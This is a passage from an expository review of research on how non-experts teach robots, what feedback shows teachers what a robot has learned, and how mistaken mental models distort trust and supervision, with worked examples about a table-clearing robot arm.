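Sena and Howard found no significant improvement between sessions across all four groups, so practice alone did little. Hedlund-Botti, Schrum and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had not yet shown that people could give sufficient demonstrations in an unfamiliar domain without instruction in how to teach it.

A robot could instead suggest what the teacher should show next. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues propose using a measure of uncertainty to choose the most informative demonstrations. This should spread demonstrations over the workspace and reduce the number needed. It would help less with errors the robot is not uncertain about. If a robot arm's camera doesn't detect a clear tumbler, the robot may be quite certain that the table there is empty, and so would not request a demonstration with glasses.

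### Twenty-five objects in five sessions

A household robot would keep learning for years, and its owner could adjust her teaching as she got to know it. *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2024) studied 60 students at the University of Waterloo who each taught a Fetch robot in five laboratory sessions, about six days apart on average. In each session, they taught it the names of five new household objects. They put an object on the table, typed a name and saved as many pictures as they liked, then asked the robot to point to objects. The students taught by labelled example, so the study can't show how people would improve at demonstrating movements.

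The researchers gave the students robots that used three learning methods, without telling them that the methods differed. The first method trained the robot only on the newest objects, so it forgot the older ones. The second retrained it on everything each time, and the third kept a separate summary of each object to avoid forgetting.

In the first session, all three robots found between 52% and 59% of the objects that people asked for. By the fifth, the forgetful robot found 26%, while the other two found 51% and 55%. In an earlier test on pictures that researchers had collected systematically, the methods used by those two robots had reached about 90% after learning 22 kinds of object from five pictures each. The students' teaching probably explains some of the gap, but the students also used different objects and chose their own tests.

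The participants' labels alone would have caused trouble. No object got the same name from everyone, and a honey container got 18 different names. Sixteen people used one name for at least two objects, such as "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug. This is ordinary English, but it puts several different things in a single category for a robot that will have to point at one particular object. One participant named a glue stick "Tom", forgot in a later session which object that was, and found out by asking the robot to point to it.

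The students noticed the forgetting, and those with the forgetful robot made 22 of the 28 interview comments about it. Yet they did not reteach old objects significantly more often than the others, and only 11 of all 60 participants ever retaught an object from an earlier session. In the forgetful-robot group, people who had programmed robots before responded by taking more pictures. They saved 11.5 per object in the last session, against 3.1 for the rest of the group, but this didn't make their robots significantly more accurate. The forgetful robot trained only on what it saw that day, so more pictures of today's bottle could not help it recognize last week's spoon, but showing it the spoon again would have.

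The programmers were a small subgroup, so the difference in pictures needs to be replicated. But their mistake is understandable, since giving a struggling pupil extra practice on the current lesson is sensible as long as it doesn't make the pupil forget earlier ones.

### Working out what the teacher believes

Instead of changing how people teach, a designer can build a robot that allows for their mistakes. Suppose the owner demonstrates with a joystick and thinks the arm stops when she lets go, but it coasts another five centimetres. If she releases the stick above the middle of the tray, the plate comes down five centimetres past the middle. A robot that copies her will learn to put plates there, and one that uses inverse reinforcement learning will infer that she likes them there.

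In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed a different reading of such mistakes. They assume that a person acts sensibly given what she believes about the effects of her actions, even if those beliefs are wrong. In a simplified form, the probability that she chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\,Q(s,a;\,R,\,\hat{D})},$$

where $R$ is the reward she is pursuing, $\hat{D}$ is her belief about how the arm responds to the controls, and $Q$ is the total reward she expects if that belief is true. The algorithm looks for the $\hat{D}$ that makes her actions most probable. If it finds that she expects no coasting, it can infer that she was aiming for the middle of the tray. It can also translate her commands while she steers, stopping the arm where she expects it to stop.

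The formula contains two unknowns, the owner's goal and her belief about how the arm moves. An owner who wants plates in the middle and doesn't know about the coasting releases the stick at the same point as one who knows about it and wants them five centimetres further on, so no number of demonstrations of this task would tell them apart. To solve this, Reddy and colleagues first estimate the belief from tasks whose goal is already known. For example, the arm's app could prompt the owner to set a plate down on a marked cross. If it lands five centimetres past the cross, the error must lie in her belief or her hand, because her goal is known.

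Even then, the estimate can go out of date. After a few evenings she will probably notice the coasting and start to release the stick early. If the arm still corrects for her old belief, it will drop the plates short. She would think the robot had got worse, and could easily adjust in the wrong direction again. The algorithm would need to keep updating its estimate of what she believes, so she would have to place more plates on crosses.

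The algorithm also has to model the right kind of belief. A model of the controls can represent a mistake about coasting, because coasting is part of how the arm moves. But when the owner gave five extra demonstrations with glasses on the table, she was mistaken about what the camera could detect. An algorithm that models only beliefs about movement would have to attribute her detours around the glasses to something else, perhaps a liking for curved paths.

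## How can a teacher tell what the robot has learned?

The owner gave her robot arm five extra demonstrations with glasses on the table, but she had no way of knowing that they had taught it nothing about glasses. The arm moved smoothly under her hand and the app saved each recording, so she thought she had dealt with the problem. A schoolteacher can check what pupils have learned by asking a question or looking at their faces. Someone teaching a robot gets such clues only if a designer has provided them, and some of those clues are misleading.

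### When does the robot learn?

People who teach other people expect them to learn during the lesson, but few robots learn that way. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a four-point scale for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching.

| Coupling | When the robot's policy changes | Example with the table-clearing arm |
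|---|---|---|
| None | Never | It keeps its factory program whatever the owner does |
| Singular | Once, after the session | It trains overnight on the evening's recordings |
| Iterative | After each attempt or stage | It pauses to update after each plate |
| Step | Continuously | It adjusts while she is still guiding it |

Many robots learn some things while they work and others afterward. A robot arm might adjust its grip during a task but wait until night to revise the order in which it clears things away.

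Dallas and colleagues place each robot on the scale twice, by when its software changes and by when its teacher appears to see it learn. The two placements can differ even when nobody means to deceive. Sophie, the simulated cook in the reward experiments, revised an estimate after every action, which puts her near the top of the scale by the first measure. Her teachers, however, mostly noticed an improvement after a restart.

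The problem is worse when a robot only appears to learn. Dallas and colleagues applied their scale to 20 papers. In three of them, the robots kept nothing from the lesson but still looked around and reacted as if they were learning. Teachers changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing, but none of this affected what the robot did later. One of these robots used its gaze in a way that suggested it was learning continuously, which none of the systems in the 20 papers actually did.

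This evidence can't show how common the illusion is, because the 20 papers all come from the 195 references in Baraka and colleagues' position paper, and Dallas and colleagues say they did not attempt a systematic review. It is also uncertain what the teachers believed. A teacher who slows down because a robot's eyes are following her hand may think only that it is watching. She may have no opinion on whether it will remember anything tomorrow, and her movements can't show whether she does.

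A false impression of learning may even help. Dallas and colleagues describe a study by Hou and colleagues in which a robot learned only after the session. For some participants, it changed position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it was already learning. These participants cared more about varying their demonstrations, and the robot performed better. But an app could encourage the owner of a robot arm that trains overnight in a similar way with an honest message, such as "Nothing has changed yet. Training starts at midnight, and different starting positions will help."

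### A glance before acting

A teacher can learn something about a robot by watching it try the task. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, call this implicit communication. In explicit communication, software turns part of what the robot has learned into a signal, such as a mark on a screen or a vibration in a wearable device when the robot is unsure. They point out that efficient learning reduces implicit communication. If an arm learns to stack bowls in two attempts instead of fifty, it will start work before its teacher has seen most of its weaknesses.

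Gaze is an obvious choice for an explicit signal because people already read it in one another. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, added it to Sophie. Before each action, the software compared its estimates $q(s,a)$ of how good the possible actions were and picked out those close to the best:

$$A^* = \{\,a : q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} q(s,a') - \beta\,\}.$$

The robot Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action whose estimated value was within a bound $\beta$ of the highest estimate. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and she estimates the value of picking up the bowl at 0.50, the tray at 0.48 and the eggs at 0.10. She looks at the bowl and then at the tray. Once rewards have raised the estimate for the bowl to 0.80, she looks only at the bowl.

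People played this version of the game online and could give Sophie hints by clicking on an object to direct her attention to it. Players who saw her glances gave 48% of their hints when she had at least three options, compared with 36% for players who didn't see them. For hints given when she had three options or fewer, the shares were 79% and 85%. (Both categories include moments with exactly three options, so each group's shares add up to more than 100%.) The differences were significant on one-sided tests. Judging by the published statistics, there were 53 players. Thomaz concludes that gaze helped people give guidance when Sophie needed it.

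However, the glances also took time. Sophie paused for up to five seconds when she had five options and for only a second when she had one, whereas without glances her pause was always the same length. People may have given more hints when she was unsure because they had longer to click. Testing a version of Sophie that paused for just as long while staring straight ahead would show whether the glances or the extra time prompted the hints.

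Close estimates don't always mean that a robot needs help, either. A robot arm may assign the same value to two equally dirty plates because it makes no difference which it picks up first. If the robot looked from one plate to the other, its owner might think it was stuck.

In another experiment, Thomaz tested nonverbal cues on Leonardo, a physical robot with more than 20 actuators in its face. People taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For nine people, Leonardo looked where they pointed, nodded, and shrugged when it hadn't understood. For another nine, it did only what the task required and revealed its state only when asked. To check that it had learned a name, people asked it to point to a button 1.4 times on average in the first group and 6.9 times in the second. The first group had less need to ask when they could see which button Leonardo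 was attending to. If someone pointed at the blue button and Leonardo kept looking at the red one, the person would quickly point at the red one and name that instead.

The effect on speed is less clear. The whole task took an average of 105 seconds with the cues and 176 without them, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .082). Thomaz found a much larger gap in sessions with at least two errors, which took 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without. Judging from the published averages, this comparison covers only six sessions with the cues and four without. The cues may also have affected who made errors, so the two groups may not be comparable. In sessions with at most one error, naming the buttons took 41 seconds with the cues and 25 without, probably because people waited for Leonardo to look back at them before going on.

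In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot use gaze to show its current guess at the right next action, so a teacher could see a wrong guess before the robot acted on it. They found that this feedback can improve both teaching and the teacher's understanding, but some people misread the gaze unless someone told them what it meant.

This is not surprising, because gaze meant something different in each experiment. Sophie looked at each object it was considering, Leonardo looked at the object it inferred the person was pointing at, and the third robot looked at its best guess. A teacher who sees her robot look at the jug can't tell from the look alone whether it is undecided, attentive or about to pick the jug up, but one sentence in the manual could explain what the robot's gaze means.

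### Questions from the robot

A robot can also ask the teacher questions through active learning, in which the software chooses the next example for the teacher to judge. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argued that each question should also show the teacher what the robot has yet to learn. Their robot, Simon, learned to recognise patterns made of paper pieces that varied in colour, shape and size.

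They illustrate the method with a simpler task, learning the word "red". Suppose a teacher shows the robot a small red circle and says it is an example. The word could then mean "red", "small", "circle", any two of these or all three, which makes seven possible definitions. The robot can next ask about a small green circle, which fits three of the definitions and doesn't fit the other four. If each fit counts as +1 and each mismatch as −1, the average is −1/7. The software looks for the question whose average is closest to zero, because the answer will then rule out about half the definitions. The robot would learn nothing by asking about a large green square, since it fits none of the seven.

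| Example | Teacher's answer | Definitions left |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | Yes | 7 |
| Small green circle | No | 4 |
| Large red circle | Yes | 2 |
| Small red square | Yes | 1 |

The mathematics worked well, but people had trouble recognising Simon's questions. Simon couldn't yet speak in this study, so it asked by pointing to the part of the pattern to be replaced, looking at a group of shapes and lighting up its ears in the requested colour. In a pilot with nine people, seven saw these gestures, and five of those seven did not realise that Simon was asking for a particular shape. Some people thought that red ears meant Simon was angry.

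The two people who understood Simon's gestured questions taught it with an average accuracy of 94% in about 20 minutes. Two people whose robot made no such gestures reached 80% in 25 minutes, and the five who misread the gestures reached 71% in 32 minutes. These groups are far too small to establish a difference, as Chao and colleagues acknowledge, but there is a plausible reason why a half-understood signal could be worse than none. About 30% of the examples from the five who misread the gestures gave Simon no new information, compared with 16% from the two who saw no gestures. The five seemed to assume that Simon was keeping track of what it still needed, so they stopped keeping track themselves.

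Most of the nine were also poor judges of how well Simon had learned. One person, who followed every request from Simon, was correctly confident that it had learned all four patterns perfectly. Everyone else's estimates of how well Simon had learned a pattern did not correlate with how well it had. Some people put it at 50% on a pattern it had learned perfectly.

Teachers were dissatisfied even when Simon asked good questions. Both people who understood its requests wanted more say in planning the lesson. One felt an urge to "disobey" and sometimes gave in out of "pity". But the two people who received no questions wished Simon could ask some.

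A robot's questions can also mislead a teacher about what it knows. If the robot asks only about what it finds hardest, the teacher may think it has learned very little. Habibian and colleagues describe a method for choosing questions that also show what the robot can already do. For example, a robot that has learned to grasp a chair leg but not where to put it might show two movements that both reach the leg and then go to different places. The teacher choosing between them sees that the robot has already learned to grasp the leg.

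A robot that can talk could say what it has learned. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a way to test whether such statements inform the teacher. People taught a simulated robot where objects belong by building a preferred arrangement and a less preferred one. They took turns with a simulated second teacher, who taught the same robot behind a screen, and they rated how much the robot had learned about each object's place. When the robot made statements, these were the participants' only source of information about the other teacher's lessons. If people's ratings are more accurate with the statements than without them, the improvement can be attributed to the statements. The set-up also resembles ordinary life, since one member of a household may not know what another has taught the robot.

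### Scoring the mismatch

With all these signals, the teacher has to notice for herself that her idea of the robot is wrong. Richter and colleagues tried to calculate the mismatch and report it to her during the lesson. Their score compares what she says she is trying to teach with what the robot learns from her example.

The learner was RiddleBot, a virtual robot that had to solve a puzzle like a small sudoku. It had to fill a grid of nine squares with tokens so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column. In each round, the teacher laid out three tokens and described her intention in at most ten words. RiddleBot learned only from the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it "unique colours". A language model, ChatGPT 4 Turbo, read the teacher's description and matched it to items on a list of possible concepts.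 The mismatch score for round $d$ is

$$S_d = 1 - \frac{\sum_i M(c_i,\mathcal{K})\cdot \text{Learned}(c_i)}{N_{\text{learned},d}}.$$

For each concept $c_i$ on the list, $M(c_i,\mathcal{K})$ is 1 if the concept matches one of the key terms $\mathcal{K}$ in the teacher's description, and $\text{Learned}(c_i)$ is 1 if the robot learned it. The sum counts the concepts that the teacher meant to teach and the robot learned, and $N_{\text{learned},d}$ counts all the concepts the robot learned in that round. A score of 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none. Richter and colleagues set the score to 1 if the robot learns nothing.

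In one of their examples, the teacher writes "different shapes and colors" and lays out a large blue circle, a medium red circle and a medium yellow square. The three colours differ but two of the shapes are the same, so the robot learns only "unique colours". Richter and colleagues give this a score of 0.5, for partial agreement. Their formula gives a different answer. The robot learned one concept, and the teacher had intended that concept, so

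$$S_d = 1 - \frac{1}{1} = 0.$$

Getting 0.5 requires dividing by the two concepts the teacher intended to teach, not by the one the robot learned. The choice matters because the printed formula ignores anything she meant to teach but didn't, while dividing by what she intended ignores anything she taught by accident. Suppose she wanted to teach unique colours and happened to use three small tokens. The robot would also learn "small", and the printed formula would give 0.5 while the other version gave 0. It is unclear which version produced the feedback in the study.

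Feedback depended on the average score over all rounds so far, so it would respond slowly late in a lesson. If a teacher had an average of 0.6 after 19 rounds and got the twentieth exactly right, scoring 0, the average would fall only to 0.57.

Richter and colleagues tested the mismatch score online with 150 people in three groups of 50. One group received feedback based on the score, another heard only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and the third received neither. Everyone had 25 rounds and saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round. The percentages in the paper imply that the highest possible score was 13 concepts.

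| | Mismatch score | Learned or not | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts taught | 10.52 | 9.54 | 8.88 |
| "I have a correct mental model" (1–5) | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| "I got helpful feedback" (1–5) | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| "I was frustrated" (1–5) | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

The group with the mismatch score clearly taught more than the group without feedback (p = .003). But that doesn't show that the teacher's intentions matter, because any useful feedback might have helped. The key comparison is with the people who heard only whether the robot had learned something, and the evidence for that difference is weak. Richter and colleagues report t(98) = 1.66 on a one-sided test, which only just reaches the 5% level. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10. The same figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 2.1 concepts for the advantage, a range that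 includes both no advantage and a substantial one.

There is still good reason to expect some benefit from the mismatch score. Suppose a teacher wants to teach "large" but lays out three small tokens. The robot learns "small", so the simpler feedback reports a success and encourages her to carry on, while the mismatch score shows that something went wrong. The score can also take values between success and failure, so part of its advantage may come from this extra detail and have little to do with intentions.

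Richter and colleagues also claim that the score improved people's understanding of the robot. Their main evidence is that the robots in that group learned faster, but their questionnaire doesn't support the claim. People who received the score rated their own mental model lowest on average, and they were less sure how the supervisor calculated its feedback than people who received the simpler kind (1.78 against 2.24). Low ratings needn't mean poor understanding, since feedback that exposes mistakes may make people more modest. Asking people to predict what the robot would learn from three new tokens would have been a better test. Richter and colleagues could also have checked whether the mismatch shrank more in one group than in the others, since everyone wrote down their intentions. They report only how many concepts people taught.

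### From a puzzle to a kitchen

RiddleBot was unusually easy to score because its designers had a complete list of what it could learn, and a single suitable example taught it a concept permanently. A neural network that controls an arm has no such list. To find out whether it has learned to leave clean plates on the table, a developer would have to test it with clean plates, much as Sena and Howard's display tested starting points in the maze. Richter and colleagues regard trials with physical robots in changing surroundings as critical. Habibian and colleagues tested one combination of signals on a physical robot arm, which people taught by guiding it by hand, and report that communicating what it had learned improved the interaction for both the teacher and the robot. This supports giving teachers feedback in general, but not this particular score.

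Richter's method does address a problem that Habibian and colleagues see across the field: researchers often measure a teacher's understanding with a questionnaire after the lesson, when it is too late to help her. It is uncertain how well measures taken during the lesson, such as where she looks, reflect what she believes. Ten words from the teacher before each demonstration are a more direct clue, and an app could make some use of them without measuring what the policy has learned. Before her five extra demonstrations, the owner might have typed "Go around the glasses". If the arm's software lists the objects it detects, the app could have searched the recordings for a glass, found none, and told her so after the first extra demonstration.

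## How does a wrong mental model distort trust and oversight?

After the owner of the table-clearing arm finishes teaching it, she supervises it. She sits at the table with a stop button in reach and decides, item by item, whether to leave it alone. Her decision depends partly on what she thinks the arm can do and partly on unrelated things, such as whether she is on the phone.

### Trust and reliance

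Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the arm carry on. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person then does it if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but not have time to switch it on. The owner may distrust her robot arm but leave it running because she is holding a baby. A trust questionnaire and a record of when people pressed the button therefore measure different things, and neither can replace the other.

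Lee and See list three kinds of information that trust can rest on: how well the machine performs, how it works, and what its designers built it for. People often infer one from another, and the inference can produce a wrong mental model. For example, an owner who has watched the arm handle plates may infer that it sees as she does and trust it with tumblers too.

People who trust automation too much may rely on it where they shouldn't (misuse), and people who trust it too little may reject automation that would have helped (disuse). Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

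### A correct average can still mislead

Suppose nine items in ten on the table are opaque and one is clear glass. Left alone, the arm succeeds with 98% of the opaque items and 50% of the glass ones, and every failure is a breakage. A breakage costs 10, in whatever unit the owner likes. Moving an item herself costs 1 and always works. The arm's overall success rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.932.$$

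If the arm succeeds with probability $p$, leaving it alone costs $10(1-p)$ on average, so stepping in is worthwhile only when $p$ is below 0.9. A supervisor who knows only the overall rate sees that 93.2% is above 90% and never steps in. She loses $10 \times 0.068 = 0.68$ per item. A supervisor who knows about the glass steps in for glass and nothing else, and she loses

$$0.9 \times 10 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.28.$$

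| When the supervisor steps in | Average loss per item |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.68 |
| For glass only | 0.28 |
| For one item in ten, at random | 0.71 |
| For every item | 1.00 |

The first supervisor is exactly right about the arm's overall reliability, yet she loses more than twice as much as the second. Stepping in more often would not help by itself, because intervening at random takes as much effort as looking after the glasses and gives a slightly worse result than doing nothing.

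Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add two requirements, which explain the first supervisor's trouble. **Resolution** is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. An owner who puts the arm's chances at 93% for plates and 91% for glasses has noticed that glass is harder, but her trust drops by two points while the arm's success rate drops by 48 points. Both of her estimates are above 90%, so she never steps in. **Specificity** is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment, including a change in the surroundings that affects how well it works. For someone with a stop button, calibrated trust has to mean relying on the robot only as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies.

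In this example, a householder would soon discover the problem. If the arm handles 20 items an evening, it picks up two glasses and breaks one of them on average. Someone supervising forty arms through a screen of monthly success rates might take far longer to notice. The householder would also take longer if the weak spot were rarer. If only one item in a thousand were glass, she would wait about 100 evenings for the first broken tumbler.

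### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people can rely on a robot more than its record justifies comes from a staged fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues ran the experiment for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), and Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", driven by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. Once the volunteer was inside the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different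 doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, even the 13 who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Because 13 is a small sample, the true share of people who would follow a robot after seeing it guide badly could be as low as about 75%.

The researchers also tried other kinds of failure with small groups. An experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, and in one version the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the main experiment, 11 of the other 16 followed the robot. Georgia Tech mentions research showing that people in a fire sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, which makes these numbers more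 surprising.

The volunteers may, however, have trusted the experimenters more than the robot, since a university is unlikely to let a robot lead students into a fire. The researchers themselves suggested, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. If the volunteers did follow the robot for such reasons, their reliance on it is weak evidence that they trusted it.

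The only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, because those mistakes should have made no difference if everyone was simply completing the experiment as instructed. At least some volunteers seem to have been judging the robot.

The participants may also have judged the robot more sensibly than the word "overtrust" implies. Someone who reads "Emergency Guide Robot" could reasonably suppose that it has a map of the fire exits and a special mode for alarms, and that its trouble finding a conference room affects neither. That mental model would be wrong about this robot, but it would show the specificity that Lee and See recommend. The experiment recorded where people walked, which is weak evidence of what they believed. A useful comparison would replace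 the robot with a lit arrow on a stand. If people followed the arrow just as readily, we would have little reason to explain the result by their ideas about robots.

Later experiments have supported part of the finding. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a remotely driven robot led 14 people to a room. Smoke alarms went off four minutes after they sat down, and the robot then guided them towards a more distant, unfamiliar exit. Twelve followed it. The robot had made no mistake beforehand, so the result supports the claim that people will follow a robot in an alarm, but it doesn't show whether they would follow one that had just failed. The full experiment recruited 114 people under various conditions, but the paper covers only these 14 because its purpose was to predict how people move when they follow a robot.

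Alan Wagner helped to run both experiments, and independent evidence is scarce. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) found only one test outside his own group's work that used a physical evacuation robot with people. In that test, the robot influenced about 12% of the evacuees to follow its guidance. The experiments no doubt differed in many ways, but the results, 12% and 100%, are so far apart that neither is a reliable estimate of how many people would follow a robot out of a burning building. Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results carry over to real emergencies.

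### What drives trust

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, note that people tend to trust automated systems at first, even with no experience of them. Performance starts to affect trust once people have seen a system in use. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, report that a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which pooled the results of 11 articles on trust in robots, found that the robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Differences in performance therefore account for about 12% of the variation in trust ($0.34^2 \approx 0.12$), which leaves plenty of room for other influences and for noise in the questionnaires.

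In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) cite an updated meta-analysis, *Evolving trust in robots* (Hancock and colleagues, 2020), for the view that trust depends on the person, the robot and the context. They conclude that trust can't directly measure how trustworthy a robot is.

Even a much higher correlation would not show that people trust robots the right amount. If everyone overestimated every robot's success rate by 30 percentage points, the correlation would be the same as if their estimates were accurate, because their trust would still rise and fall with performance. To test calibration, researchers need to measure trust and reliability on the same scale, or count how often people relied on a robot when they shouldn't have.

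### After the robot fails

The 2017 study by Robinette and colleagues measured both what people said about a robot and whether they used it. Two online experiments recruited 106 and 129 people, who had to find their way out of a simulated office building twice. Before each attempt, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or led people to a corner with no exit and stopped there.

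Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot guided badly. Saying that they trusted the robot also correlated quite closely with people's choice to use it (0.745). If half had said they trusted it and half had used it, about 87% of people's answers would have matched their choices. However, people answered the question after they had chosen and walked through the maze, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done.

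In this experiment, people who abandoned the robot guide after one mistake showed good judgement rather than disuse, because the robot always performed in the second round as it had in the first. They had calibrated their trust better than those who gave the bad guide another chance.

The volunteers in the smoke behaved differently. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that danger may explain the contrast, because people who feel threatened may hand over responsibility to the robot. That is possible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. People in the maze chose from a menu and didn't know where the exit was, while the volunteers had a physical robot gesturing at them and already knew one way out. The explanation also requires that the volunteers felt in danger, and the main objection to the evacuation experiment is that they may not have.

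A robot can try to win trust back. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 30 university students and a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the students were building, and in a second it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task, it first succeeded and looked glad, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. After each event, the students filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

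| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Before working with the robot, the students had given it 65.3. The apology appears to have recovered 44% of the points lost in the fetching task (8.6 of 19.5) and 38% in the counting task. But every student got an apology, so some of the recovery may have come from answering the same questions again a little later.

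The questionnaire measures how friendly and pleasant people find the robot, as well as how reliable. After the apology in the fetching task, warmth scores returned to the high 70s, while competence scores reached only the low 60s. Much of the "repaired" trust was therefore a better opinion of the robot's friendliness. This is an understandable response to an apology, but it doesn't help people decide whether to check the robot's next count.

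Naderi and colleagues also asked the students whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, and 90% agreed after one failure and 63% after two. Their answers are closer to a measure of reliance than friendliness ratings are, but they are still stated intentions. The averages for the second task cover all 30 students, including those who had said no, so refusing apparently had no consequences. A measure of reliance would record how often students recounted the bricks themselves before and after the failure.

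Repairing trust is desirable only if trust has fallen too far. Suppose the arm breaks a tumbler and its owner starts moving glasses out of its way. If a charming apology persuades her to stop, her average loss rises from 0.28 per item back to 0.68. A message such as "I can't detect clear glass, so please move the glasses first" would help her more, provided it was true and she acted on it, even if it lowered her score on a trust questionnaire.

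### Too little trust

After a fright with a tumbler, the owner might instead step in for every item. Her loss is then 1.00 per item, which is worse than if she ignored the arm altogether. She has correctly learned that the arm breaks things, but she also applies this to plates and jugs, which it handles successfully 98% of the time.

Needless intervention can last longer than misplaced trust because it keeps the owner from seeing that she is wrong. Suppose the maker replaces the camera and the arm now succeeds with 98% of glasses as well. The best policy is to leave it alone, which loses 0.20 per item. An owner who keeps moving the glasses loses 0.28, and she never sees that the arm can now handle them. An owner who trusts the arm too much will eventually learn of her mistake when it breaks something. The cautious owner could safely test the arm on a few old jam jars that she doesn't mind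 losing.

People can also step in needlessly even if they don't generally distrust the robot. If a stiff joint makes the arm swing wide around the jug, an owner who expects it to reach like a person may press stop because they think it is about to hit the lamp, although it would have missed by ten centimetres.

### What a supervisor has to do

To save a tumbler, the owner has to notice that something needs her attention, predict what the arm will do, and stop it in time. Different mistaken beliefs can prevent each of these steps.

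People can miss a robot's failure when they assume that a robot in trouble will look as if it is in trouble. The maze experiment left out some kinds of failure because people in pilot tests couldn't tell that the robot had failed. One robot searched the whole building except for the place where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another almost reached the exit and then kept driving into a wall, but people didn't understand that it was colliding. A human guide in either position would have looked embarrassed or asked for help. The 53% fall in trust therefore reflects only failures that people could easily recognise.

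Telling supervisors to be more suspicious may not solve this. Lee and See describe an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. One result is weak evidence, but general wariness clearly doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a particular fault. Supervisors may benefit more from knowing which moments deserve attention, including critical states, in which the choice of action matters much more than usual.

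Most errors about a robot's perception, goals and learning cause harm by leading people to predict its behavior wrongly. An owner who thinks a robot arm has seen a glass will keep expecting it to turn aside until the glass falls over, however closely she watches. A better view of the table wouldn't help, because she already has all the visual information she needs and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

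**Stepping in on time** depends on what she believes about the stop button. Suppose the arm moves at 40 centimetres a second, she needs one second to react, and the arm coasts for five centimetres after she presses the button. She has to decide while the dish is still at least 45 centimetres from the tumbler. If she believes the arm stops dead, she will think 40 centimetres is enough, and the dish will travel five centimetres too far. She may also wait because she thinks a remote operator or the arm's own safety system will act, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

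A failure at any one of these steps is enough to lose the glass. If the owner manages each step nine times in ten, given that she has managed the one before, she saves the glass from the arm in $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of cases. Her average loss is then

$$0.18 + 0.1 \times (0.729 \times 1 + 0.271 \times 5) \approx 0.39,$$

where 0.18 is the unavoidable loss on opaque items and 5 is the expected cost of leaving the arm alone with a glass. That is still much better than 0.68. But if she is convinced that the arm sees glass, she never reaches for the button, and her loss is 0.68 however attentive and quick she is.

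If she knows about the glasses, she can clear them away before she switches the arm on. Each glass she clears still counts as a loss of 1, but her average loss returns to 0.28, and she doesn't have to react quickly.

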